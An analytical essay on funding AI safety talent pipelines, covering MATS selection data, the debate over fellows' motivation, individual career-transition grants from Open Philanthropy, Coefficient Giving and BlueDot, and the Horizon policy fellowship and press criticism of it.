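Predicting whom mentors will choose is useful only if mentors choose well. After each cohort, mentors rate their fellows on skill in the subject, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and how much they share the program's mission. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test that applicants used to take. In the last two columns, a correlation of 1 would mean that fellows with higher scores always got higher ratings,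 and 0 would mean that scores and ratings were unrelated.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' overall rating | Correlation with "mission alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The test predicted who got into MATS but not who then did well. The analysis therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

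That conclusion goes a little further than the data allow, because mentors only rate people who got in. Applicants with poor coding scores got in only if something else impressed a mentor, while excellent coders could get in with weaker skills in other areas. As a result, even a useful skill can look useless among the people admitted. The results are good evidence against using the test to choose between strong applicants, but they can't show what would happen if MATS stopped checking whether people can code.

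The rest of the application doesn't predict ratings much better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in fellows' ratings could be predicted from their applications. The share runs from 0 percent, when the prediction is no better than guessing the average for everyone, to 100 percent, when it gets every rating right. It was 8 percent in cohort 7, 34 percent in cohort 8 and 26 percent in cohort 9. The commentary gives the share as "at most" about a quarter, but it was clearly higher in cohort 8.

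Still, a quarter may be too high. Each calculation covers between 55 and 67 people, and the ones for cohorts 8 and 9 use at least seven facts about each person. With so few people, seven random numbers would appear to explain 10 percent or more by chance. But applications probably explain more of the differences across the whole applicant pool than among the fellows, who had all passed the same filters.

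Some of the remaining variation must come from things that happen later, such as whether the project works out or the fellow gets along with the mentor. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors' four marks for a fellow mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression and choose all four marks to match it. It therefore makes sense to use the score to remove weak applicants without worrying much about the order of the strong ones. A funder would probably gain very little by paying for a more elaborate selection process.

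I'm more wary of the analysis's suggestion to point out references from AI safety organizations to reviewers. Of the types of reference, these best predicted mentors' choices, but people who have them already have contacts in the field and are more likely to get into it without MATS. Giving them preference could produce better fellows but a smaller counterfactual impact.

### Ten weeks, and then often much longer

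In 2025 the main program lasted ten weeks in Berkeley, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*. Fellows got a stipend, accommodation, travel costs, an office, seminars and computing resources. Their mentors came from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows usually share a mentor, and in winter 2024–25 the median fellow's mentor had three fellows.

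Experiments on AI models can be expensive. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000 for the research costs of that winter's projects. That is about $8,250 for each of the 80 fellows MATS had planned for, on top of their housing, food and stipends.

Fellows increasingly stay on after the ten-week program. *Apply to MATS 7.0* offered an optional four-month extension, and by the next cohort the extension was six to twelve months for selected fellows. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* lists alumni separately as, for example, 8.0 and 8.1, and the second label appears to mean the extension. If so, about 44 percent of cohort 6 stayed on, 63 percent of cohort 7 and 78 percent of cohort 8.

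Fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to have published something than those who didn't: 94 percent against 62 percent in cohort 6, and 63 percent against 48 percent in cohort 8. They had more time, and MATS had chosen them because they were doing well, so the extension itself may explain only part of the difference. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* records a grant of $709,567 to let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research, or at least about $71,000 each. Because most people stay for most of a year, the program is closer to a first research job than to a summer course, and the old figure of $49,000 per fellow is probably out of date.

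Mentors tend to be pleased with the results. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77 percent of the fellows they evaluated could write a paper for a top conference within a year, 41 percent could get a job offer from a safety team, and 16 percent could found a new safety organization.

### Has the bar gone up?

In late 2025 Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. To Oliver Habryka it was obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, so he thought something must have gone badly wrong with how MATS evaluates people. He said that by the end of the program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He thought they might be better at machine learning than earlier participants but were worse contributors to the field.

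Kidd pointed to the acceptance rate, which fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). It was 5.7 percent in summer 2026. A falling rate is weak evidence that the fellows are better. If a program takes the best 30 of 90 applicants one year, and the next year 810 weak ones apply as well, its acceptance rate falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent and its fellows are no better. Habryka argued that a lower rate means the program has become more prestigious, and that prestige attracts people who want the credential and have learned what MATS looks for.

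Kidd also said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. The later analysis doesn't support this. Average ratings were 7.20 out of 10 in cohort 6, 7.34 in cohort 7, 7.16 in cohort 8 and 7.52 in cohort 9. Cohort 9 hadn't taken place when Kidd wrote, and the three before it show no trend. He may have been thinking of earlier cohorts. The ratings also don't show the decline Habryka saw. They may be a poor way to compare cohorts, since the mentors change and a mentor who has had excellent fellows may rate the next ones more harshly.

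Habryka suspected that if ratings were rising, it was only because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and MATS had found people who had it. Kidd said this was basically correct. He said more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, which he considers a strength. He added that some of the mentors Habryka respects also choose fellows for research ability and expect them to learn strategy on the job.

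They agree about what has changed but disagree about whether a safety researcher needs to care about the danger. Those who think it isn't necessary point out that someone can build excellent tools for alignment research out of curiosity or pride in the work. One commenter adds that senior researchers have more ideas than they can test, which makes people who can do the testing more valuable than further opinions about strategy. Habryka answers that MATS has no control over people once they leave, and that someone who is only curious about AI, or only wants an interesting job, will find better-paid work making AI more powerful. He thinks the best way for the field to influence what researchers work on is therefore to select for the right motives and encourage them.

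A story from another program supports him. A person who helped recruit at safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious effect was on a participant who was uninterested in AI safety at first but was persuaded. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The participant apparently did care about safety by the end of the workshop, or said so, which suggests that selecting people for their concern about safety may not solve the problem.

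An alumnus of cohorts 4 and 8 gave a more mixed account. In cohort 8 they met people who had never really thought about existential risk, but they believed most of the cohort was very concerned about it. They thought quality had gone down slightly, with fewer people who impressed them a lot, though cohort 4 had also had more who were very incompetent. This fits another reader's suggestion, which the reader admitted was mostly armchair reasoning, that early MATS attracted people who were devoted to a subject few others took seriously and who varied widely. On this view, choosing for coding skill raises the average but may leave fewer outstanding people. If most of a cohort's value comes from two or three of its members, the early cohorts could have been worse on average and still have done more good.

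The alumnus proposed testing applicants, without internet access or a language model, on questions such as why a trained system might seek power. Someone replied that applicants could easily prepare for the test, but agreed that mentors may think too much about finishing the current project and too little about what fellows do afterward. They also agreed that MATS has enough applicants to select for both skill and motives. That seems right to me. Each mentor needs a capable assistant for ten weeks, but the funder is paying for the decades of work that follow, so it makes sense for MATS to consider fellows' later careers.

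It does so to some extent. Cohort 10's applicants got a separate mark for how well their thinking about AI risk fit the program's, and according to the analysis, this screen is effective and takes little effort. But the main formula has no term for motivation, and in all three cohorts with data, mentors gave better coders somewhat lower marks for sharing the mission. The same selection effect could explain this, because weaker coders may have needed more commitment to get in. Still, the pattern fits what one would expect if Habryka were right. MATS could look into it by publishing each cohort's average mission mark separately from the other three marks.

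One MATS mentor cared less about whether fellows feared catastrophe than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and thought most projects at the latest poster session looked shallow. Ten weeks is short, and a fellow's career benefits most from something they can show an employer. Competition for the extension probably adds to the pressure. The mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole ten weeks just thinking. MATS has tried reading groups and workshops on AI safety strategy many times, but according to Kidd few fellows took much part.

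### Other fellowships

SPAR, the research program that Kairos runs, is remote, can be done alongside a job or degree, and doesn't pay a stipend, so it can accept about 300 people at a time, roughly three times as many as MATS. Coefficient Giving funds SPAR through its $50 million grant to Kairos.

The others are closer to MATS. Constellation, one of the capacity-building team's biggest grantees, runs the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. In Britain, ERA grew out of a Cambridge fellowship that received $822,620 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave ERA $2,344,072 in 2025, about a tenth of MATS's grant that year. Pivotal and LASR Labs run fellowships in London.

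Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant does significantly less for the field than the average MATS fellow. He is probably right, but he also noted that there could be plenty of confounders. MATS can reject 19 of every 20 applicants, so its fellows should do better afterward even if both programs taught equally well. SPAR also requires a much smaller commitment, so a student can try research for a few hours a week and find out that they dislike it without first moving to California.

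## Paying individuals to change careers

Since 2018, Open Philanthropy has given money directly to people who need it for something no program offers, such as a master's degree, an unpaid internship at a think tank, or a few months away from work to learn enough to apply for jobs. MATS pays its fellows a stipend, but only during the program and only if a mentor picks them. A direct grant can go to someone in a country with no AI safety organizations, and it can start when the person is ready. But a grantee who works alone has no mentor to notice when a project isn't making progress.

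### Two students and a few programmers

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave two AI researchers a total of about $159,000 over two years, or about $40,000 per person per year, for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. It wanted to support "value-aligned and qualified" people early in their careers, so it selected for motives as well as ability.

In June of that year it also gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI would use the money to give stipends and guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected each transition to take three to six months.

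Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, handled the applications. He reported early on that three people had received grants, all of whom he had met while recruiting for MIRI. The two who had finished had both reproduced several reinforcement learning papers. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a data science job but still hoped to work on safety later. Two people are too few to judge the program by, but the second case shows why funding programmers to change careers is fairly safe, since they can usually go back to a well-paid job if the transition fails.

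### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was much larger, supporting 41 doctoral students in machine learning for about $9 million, or $220,000 each. It offered students $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, for up to five years (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*).

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years |
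|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 |

The 2021 row uses the figures from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and $1,000,000 for that year but names five people. It explains that the 2022 class cost less per person partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows.

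Fellows didn't have to work on safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, staff looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI, then gave fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable. Catherine Olsson, who helped choose the 2020 class, said most fellows were not early-career safety researchers.

The money probably changed few decisions about whether to do a doctorate. Bergal invited applications from students who already had funding, and Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when he joined the 2022 class. The fellowship was more likely to affect what people worked on and whom they knew. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, and some were soon training others. According to Open Philanthropy, Chris Maddison, from the first class, was already co-supervising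 Dami Choi when she joined the third.

Some fellows became prominent in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Ethan Perez went to Anthropic to do safety research. Others are better known for capabilities work. Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models. Open Philanthropy had noted when it chose him that he was looking for ways to scale neural networks toward trillions of parameters. It has published no follow-up of all 41 fellows, so most of the evidence about their later careers comes from a few well-known people in safety and capabilities.

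Open Philanthropy lists no class of fellows after 2022 and doesn't say why it stopped. A shortage of staff may have contributed. Bergal wrote in 2023 that only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on technical safety grants, and choosing five fellows from 397 applicants takes a lot of reading. Five years of support also looks less attractive to a funder that expects powerful AI soon. The Future of Life Institute has paused its own PhD fellowship, which pays the same stipend, while it reconsiders the program's direction.

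### From scholarships to career changes

Open Philanthropy also funded people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* records $593,540 for them in March 2020. Some applicants couldn't accept the funding until they knew whether a graduate school would admit them.

The same year, Open Philanthropy started a broader program for people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $1,766,373 in February 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists $4,830,145 a year later. Both amounts covered two years. The money was mainly for graduate study, and *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future* repeated this focus when applications reopened.

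By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed the program "career development and transition funding", opened it to people later in their careers, and merged its biosecurity scholarships into it. Staff said they had already been funding much more than degrees, though they expected degrees to remain a large share of the grants.

Julian Hazell (2023), in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, described twelve kinds of people Open Philanthropy hoped would apply, based partly on conversations with experts about what the field was missing. His examples include:

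- a hardware engineer at a company like Nvidia or TSMC who is interested in using chips to help countries or companies coordinate on AI
- a security specialist who has protected a big tech company's data and wants to stop thieves from stealing advanced AI systems
- a lawyer who knows antitrust or liability law
- a Washington policy professional, ideally one who has worked with both parties
- an economist who studies growth and wants to forecast the effects of AI

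Most of the twelve have already had a career. Few people like them are in student groups, and an eight-week course may help them less than time to work out where their knowledge applies.

### Applying now

Coefficient Giving accepts applications from any country and at any career stage. It gives examples of people it would fund, from a final-year undergraduate who wants a PhD to a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a rough budget, a résumé, any university transcripts, and answers to a few other questions. Staff aim to decide within six weeks and sometimes hold a short video interview. The program has no fixed number of grants.

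Open Philanthropy looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks and have the skills to contribute. Applicants' plans may be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, but they must explain how they would enter the career they want and how that career would reduce the risks.

Applicants who have other funding can sometimes qualify, such as doctoral students whose university funding restricts their research or requires a lot of teaching. Grantees must report any other income during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then reduce or shorten the grant. This leaves more money for other grants, but it also gives grantees less reason to take a part-time job they might learn from.

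The program gave $7,486,651 from 2022 to June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, less than a third of the 2025 grant to MATS. Good Ventures doesn't say how many people received grants or how much of the money went to people moving into AI. It is unclear whether the total includes the $4.8 million from February 2022. If it doesn't, the two add up to $12.3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives a total of $6,759,767 as of November 2024. If both totals were up to date, monthly spending over the next seven months was roughly half the earlier rate.

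There are no public figures for how many grantees went on to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, all of whom did. Alexandra Souly left Microsoft, took a master's degree at University College London and now tests AI models at the UK AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, spent four months on part-time study and internships before joining the research group Epoch AI. Cecil Abungu used one grant to move from constitutional law to AI governance and a second for a PhD at Cambridge. He says he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree without the second grant.

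Bryce Cai's account is the most useful because he estimates what would have happened without the grant. He had co-founded a biology software company and planned to study AI safety on his own, but dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. There he built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins, and the internship led to a full-time job working on biosecurity evaluations and safeguards. Cai says the grant "took a large weight off" his back, and that he would have changed careers several months later without it.

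Better data should be possible, because another Coefficient Giving fund, one that supports career programs across several causes, judged its grants by how many high-impact career changes they could produce per dollar.

### What six months would have to buy

Farah is an invented software engineer who earns $120,000 a year and wants six months to learn interpretability and apply for jobs. She asks for $40,000:

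- $27,000 for living costs
- $3,000 for health insurance
- $4,000 for computing
- $6,000 for a conference and a visit to a research center

If a year of a grantee's safety work is worth $50,000 more to the funder than it costs to employ her, the grant pays for itself if it adds at least 0.8 years of such work on average.

| What the grant changes (all invented) | Expected years added | Cost per added year |
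|---|---|---|
| Her chance of a ten-year safety career rises from 30% to 60% | 3 | $13,000 |
| The same, but her work stays useful for only three years | 0.9 | $44,000 |
| Her chance of a ten-year career rises from 30% to 35% | 0.5 | $80,000 |
| She would have entered anyway, six months later | 0.5 | $80,000 |
| She would have entered anyway, three months later | 0.25 | $160,000 |

Only the first two rows pass. To break even, the grant has to raise her chance of a ten-year career by 8 percentage points, or of a three-year one by 27. A grant like Cai's, which saves only a few months, would not break even unless the funder thought a year of the person's work was worth much more than $50,000 above its cost. That is plausible, since the advisers to the 2020 survey would have given up $150,000 to keep one promising person in the field.

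Farah also pays for part of the transition herself, since she gives up $60,000 in salary and gets $27,000 to live on. If the funder matched her salary, the grant would cost $73,000 and would have to raise her chance of a ten-year career by about 15 percentage points. The larger grant makes sense only if she would refuse the smaller one. A student would probably accept the smaller grant, but a chip engineer with a mortgage might not. Funders have paid very different amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* describes a grant of $19,231 for one person's research, while the average career transition grant from BlueDot is about $63,000.

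### A degree or a trial, a record or an interview

BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants so far. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* generally excludes master's degrees and PhDs, because for most people they aren't the most direct route to useful work. A short trial of independent study is also cheaper, and lets someone who dislikes research find out in months. But a PhD student has a supervisor whose own reputation benefits from the student's success, and leaves with a qualification that employers outside AI safety recognize, while six months of independent study provides neither. With little time left before powerful AI, the trial looks better, at least for someone who can already write code or knows how governments work.

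BlueDot also checks people more closely than Coefficient Giving does. It asks for evidence of recent work, interviews promising applicants, and requires weekly updates after it pays them. Coefficient Giving relies mostly on documents and may ask outside advisers for their opinion. Experience at MATS suggests that even long applications predict later performance only weakly, so watching someone work may be more informative than a better form. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 "rapid grants" of up to $20,000, which average about $3,200 each. BlueDot could give its larger awards to people who had used one of these small grants well.

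For several weeks starting in May 2026, BlueDot helped evaluate Coefficient Giving's applicants, though Coefficient Giving made the final decisions. BlueDot can't send money to India or China, so applicants there have to rely on Coefficient Giving or another source of funding.

### When the money runs out

Most grants end before the career change is secure. *Uncommon career advice*, a post on the EA Forum, describes someone who worked on a project for a year with a grant, applied for another year and was rejected. It compares this to being fired by a manager who has never met you. Its author also worried about when to send a follow-up email to the person deciding whether they would keep their job.

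Oliver Habryka advised against quitting a job on the promise of one year of funding from Open Philanthropy. He argued that career changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on whether the grantee's work suited the funder's politics or public image. He also said he would largely discount staff members' assurances about future grants. He suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder willing to cover the gap.

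Habryka wasn't a neutral observer, because his own organization could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, and he called his account of its motives speculative. When another reader asked for examples beyond his own dealings with Open Philanthropy, he named work on the moral status of AI systems as one area it had stopped funding. But the practical advice doesn't depend on why a funder might refuse to renew funding.

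Mathieu Putz, a member of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, replied that the grants were one-off by default and that most grantees seemed to know this. Apart from those for PhDs, most grants lasted less than a year, and staff sometimes told independent researchers that a renewal was unlikely. He guessed that most grantees found paid work within a year. Habryka answered that few organizations could pay for good safety work, and that people under financial pressure tend to end up working at the big AI companies. Neither had figures, and a count of where past grantees worked a year later would have settled much of the argument.

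Working alone is also riskier than being an employee. If a project fails, an employee usually has a manager who can suggest another, but an independent researcher may hear nothing until the renewal decision. BlueDot's regular check-ins should help, as should invitations like Cai's to spend a week at Constellation.

A second funder would reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving, but one of the main alternatives, the Long-Term Future Fund, has closed. It paid for Marius Hobbhahn's first safety research. Bergal, who once chaired it, estimated that only about a tenth of its better applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's departing managers writes that some grants, including those to individuals, could be legally complex. A new Transformative AI Fund will make small grants to individuals at any time, and much of the old fund's remaining money will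 go through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that Habryka started. Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, is one of the donors to the first Lightcone Commons round.

Grant terms can also make stopping easier. Under Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, someone who lost interest in the fellowship's aims could leave and still receive three more months of funding. BlueDot takes back any remaining grant money when a grantee finds a full-time job, which is reasonable because the grantee then has a salary. Someone whose grant ends without a job offer has neither grant money nor a salary. If Farah's applications took four months longer than her grant, she would need about $20,000 in savings for rent, food and insurance, but people without savings are the ones who most need a grant.

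## Placing technologists in government: from the Technology Policy Fellowship to Horizon

Someone who uses a career grant to study AI policy still has to find an office in Washington willing to take them on, and an engineer who has never written a policy memo is a risky hire. A funded fellowship removes most of that risk because a nonprofit trains the engineer and pays them for a year or two. The office gets a full-time worker for free and can hire them later.

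Open Philanthropy started the Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021. After one cohort, it handed the work to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This stage of the pipeline has drawn a lot of attention from reporters and watchdogs because fellows can help write rules on subjects their funder cares about.

### Who pays and who supervises

Congress and federal agencies normally pay their own staff. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites the same law. Nonprofits don't need the Act to fund fellows at think tanks, which are private employers.

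The host supervises the fellow and directs the work, according to Opportunity Desk (2026), a website that lists fellowships. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* explains that fellows in congressional offices may draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. Fellows at agencies edit policy documents, brief officials and coordinate with other agencies. At think tanks they mostly do research.

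Hosts have good reason to want technologists. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as late as October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most members' staff handle AI along with several other subjects and get their technical knowledge from committee staff.

Remco Zwetsloot, who has run the fellowship from the start, began helping to recruit for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and he had few programs to send the technical applicants to.

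### The first fifteen fellows

Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on the EA Forum in summer 2021. The launch post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy*, described the aim as growing the community of people who work where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". In a question-and-answer thread, *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organizers said they were particularly excited to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biotechnology. They also considered applicants' fit for policy work.

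Applicants in the second round, for placements in 2023, sent a résumé, short answers about their motives and experience, and an essay of up to 500 words. Those who wanted a think tank placement also sent a writing sample. Outside advisers helped Open Philanthropy choose among the applicants.

Fellows chosen for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks so they could keep their jobs, spending 7 to 10 hours a week plus two weekends. They learned how the government works and practiced writing for policymakers. They then had two months to find a host. Staff introduced them to hiring managers, coached them for interviews and gave feedback on their writing, but anyone who didn't find a host had to leave the program. Fellows bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organization, then had three more weeks to find an office.

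Most fellows got $105,000 a year for an initial 12 months. Junior fellows, mainly recent graduates at think tanks, got $70,000 a year for an initial six months. All fellows also got $15,000 a year toward health care and up to $3,000 a year for professional development, plus $3,000 for moving if they needed it. Fellows could stay for a second term if they, their host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be low enough to put off people who would never accept a government salary afterward.

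All 15 finalists in the first round found a host. Open Philanthropy lists where they went in 2022:

- Ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including two each to Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Health Security.
- Three went to federal agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Pentagon's policy office.
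- Two went to the Senate, one to a Commerce subcommittee and the other to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico.

So the first cohort of a program known for placing people in government put only a third of them there.

The cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, nearly four times the cost of a place in the early MATS cohorts. Salaries account for most of the difference. At the second round's rates, 15 full fellows would have received at most $1.89 million in their first year. The other $1 million or so presumably covered training, staff and some second terms.

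### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

The organizers warned in 2021 that if Open Philanthropy didn't repeat the program, the most likely reason would be a lack of people to run it. Zwetsloot says the plan was always to set up a separate organization. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy housed the project for the first cycle. The fellows who trained in early 2023 were already Horizon fellows. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon launch grants, and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year.

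Zwetsloot now leads Horizon with Joan Gass, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs. The fellowship has changed little. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists 2026 stipends of $113,000 and $75,000. Applicants now take short paid work tests as well as interviews, according to an advertisement that Rise reposted.

Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on August 30, 2026. Those chosen will train from January to March and start work by summer. They will join a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). If Horizon counts the 2022 cohort, that averages about 20 a year.

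Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution, and that the government needed its own permanent expertise. Horizon has since added cheaper ways of helping people. It publishes career guides and, in 2026, invited applications to a part-time remote Career Accelerator with mentoring and up to $100,000 in career funding, according to its newsletter, *Launchpad*. The funding could cover a policy degree or support someone through an unpaid internship without their first having to win one of the fellowship's 20 or so places.

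### What the 100 percent counts

Horizon reports that all of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or public service, or to graduate programs. The 2025 advertisement lists the Senate Commerce Committee, the Government Accountability Office, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the Pardee RAND Graduate School among their destinations.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, also gives a figure of 100 percent, but describes it as the share who stayed in policy and public service roles. A doctoral student would count under Horizon's definition but arguably not under this one. Grantable says more than 90 percent of alumni are in full-time policy roles. All three figures are very high, and they can all be roughly true if a few alumni are studying.

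The 100 percent figure is a weaker measure of what the program changed, because people apply when they want to work in policy, and some already do. Open Philanthropy notes that Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, a fellow in the first cohort, had been a program officer at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and was a part-time doctoral student in health security, so it would have been surprising if she had left the field. An engineer from a technology company who stays in government is better evidence, but the figure counts both equally. It also leaves out any finalist who didn't find a host, since Horizon wouldn't have counted that person as a fellow.

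### Would TechCongress have taken them anyway?

When Open Philanthropy started the Technology Policy Fellowship, TechCongress already placed technologists in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed scientists in Congress and in agencies. The fellowship's organizers said in 2021 that they expected the experience to closely resemble both programs. The clearest difference was that only Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed people in think tanks, where two-thirds of its first cohort went.

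For a fellow who could have gotten into TechCongress, the new program may have changed very little. But the government may still have gained an extra fellow, because TechCongress would have given the place to its next choice. Whether it did depends on whether stipends or host offices were in short supply. If older programs were turning away good people because they couldn't afford more stipends, the new program added almost one fellow for each stipend it paid for. If only a few Senate offices had room for a newcomer and the patience to supervise one, a Horizon fellow may have taken a place that would otherwise have gone to an AAAS fellow.

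The evidence favors the first possibility. All 15 finalists found hosts, and the partner that trained the congressional fellows had placed all of the dozens of people it had trained, so there seem to have been more places than fellows. But hosts may have accepted fellows mainly because they were free, and the easy matching doesn't show how good the next-best candidates were.

Horizon has also funded the programs it might be competing with. Impala's nonprofit database profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. If these grants paid for extra places, they increased the total number of technologists in government, whichever program each fellow joined.

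Open Philanthropy's clearest contribution was a preference for technologists who worried about the long-term effects of AI. TechCongress would have sent technologists to Congress anyway, but without that preference. From the funder's point of view, the preference may have been most of the benefit, and it is also what critics object to.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into these fellows. According to Lazzaro, it found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on AI legislation, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue.

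Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

Those are facts about who paid the fellows and where they worked. Politico also linked the fellows to "a powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and reported critics' fear that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies. These claims are inferences from the funder's views and the fellows' positions. The worry is reasonable, but Lazzaro's account includes no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit Open Philanthropy, or of Open Philanthropy asking one to.

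Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert. The charge is unfair to the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy had published the fellows' names and hosts, including Max Katz in Heinrich's office. But a lobbyist or voter dealing with Heinrich's office would have had little reason to look for Katz on a foundation's website.

### How independent is Horizon?

Zwetsloot answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy the next month. He said he had run the project independently from the beginning, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and hosts decide what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes and, according to fundsforNGOs, from companies and governments. He also said, of fellows from AI companies, that some former employees were quite critical of the companies.

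The claim of independence from the beginning is hard to reconcile with the first round. Open Philanthropy had its own program officer for the fellowship, Luke Muehlhauser. The organizers openly preferred applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's priorities, and second terms needed the funder's approval. Zwetsloot may well have managed the daily work without interference, but the funder's preferences had already affected who got in. Horizon now says it doesn't screen for ideology, which is a change from 2021.

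The rule about donors prevents anyone from buying a particular amendment. It does little about a donor who wants more people in government who take AI risk seriously, because that donor has no specific outcome to ask for.

Horizon's best defense is the range of its hosts and fellows. According to the Washington Examiner, by late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against overly burdensome regulation. This range is good evidence that Horizon doesn't favor a party, but it is a weaker answer to Politico's complaint, because concern about long-term AI risk isn't confined to either party.

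Horizon's funding is less varied than "many donors" suggests. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to list the money it received from 2022 to 2024:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11,837,990 | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 11% |
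| Seven others | $859,741 | 3% |

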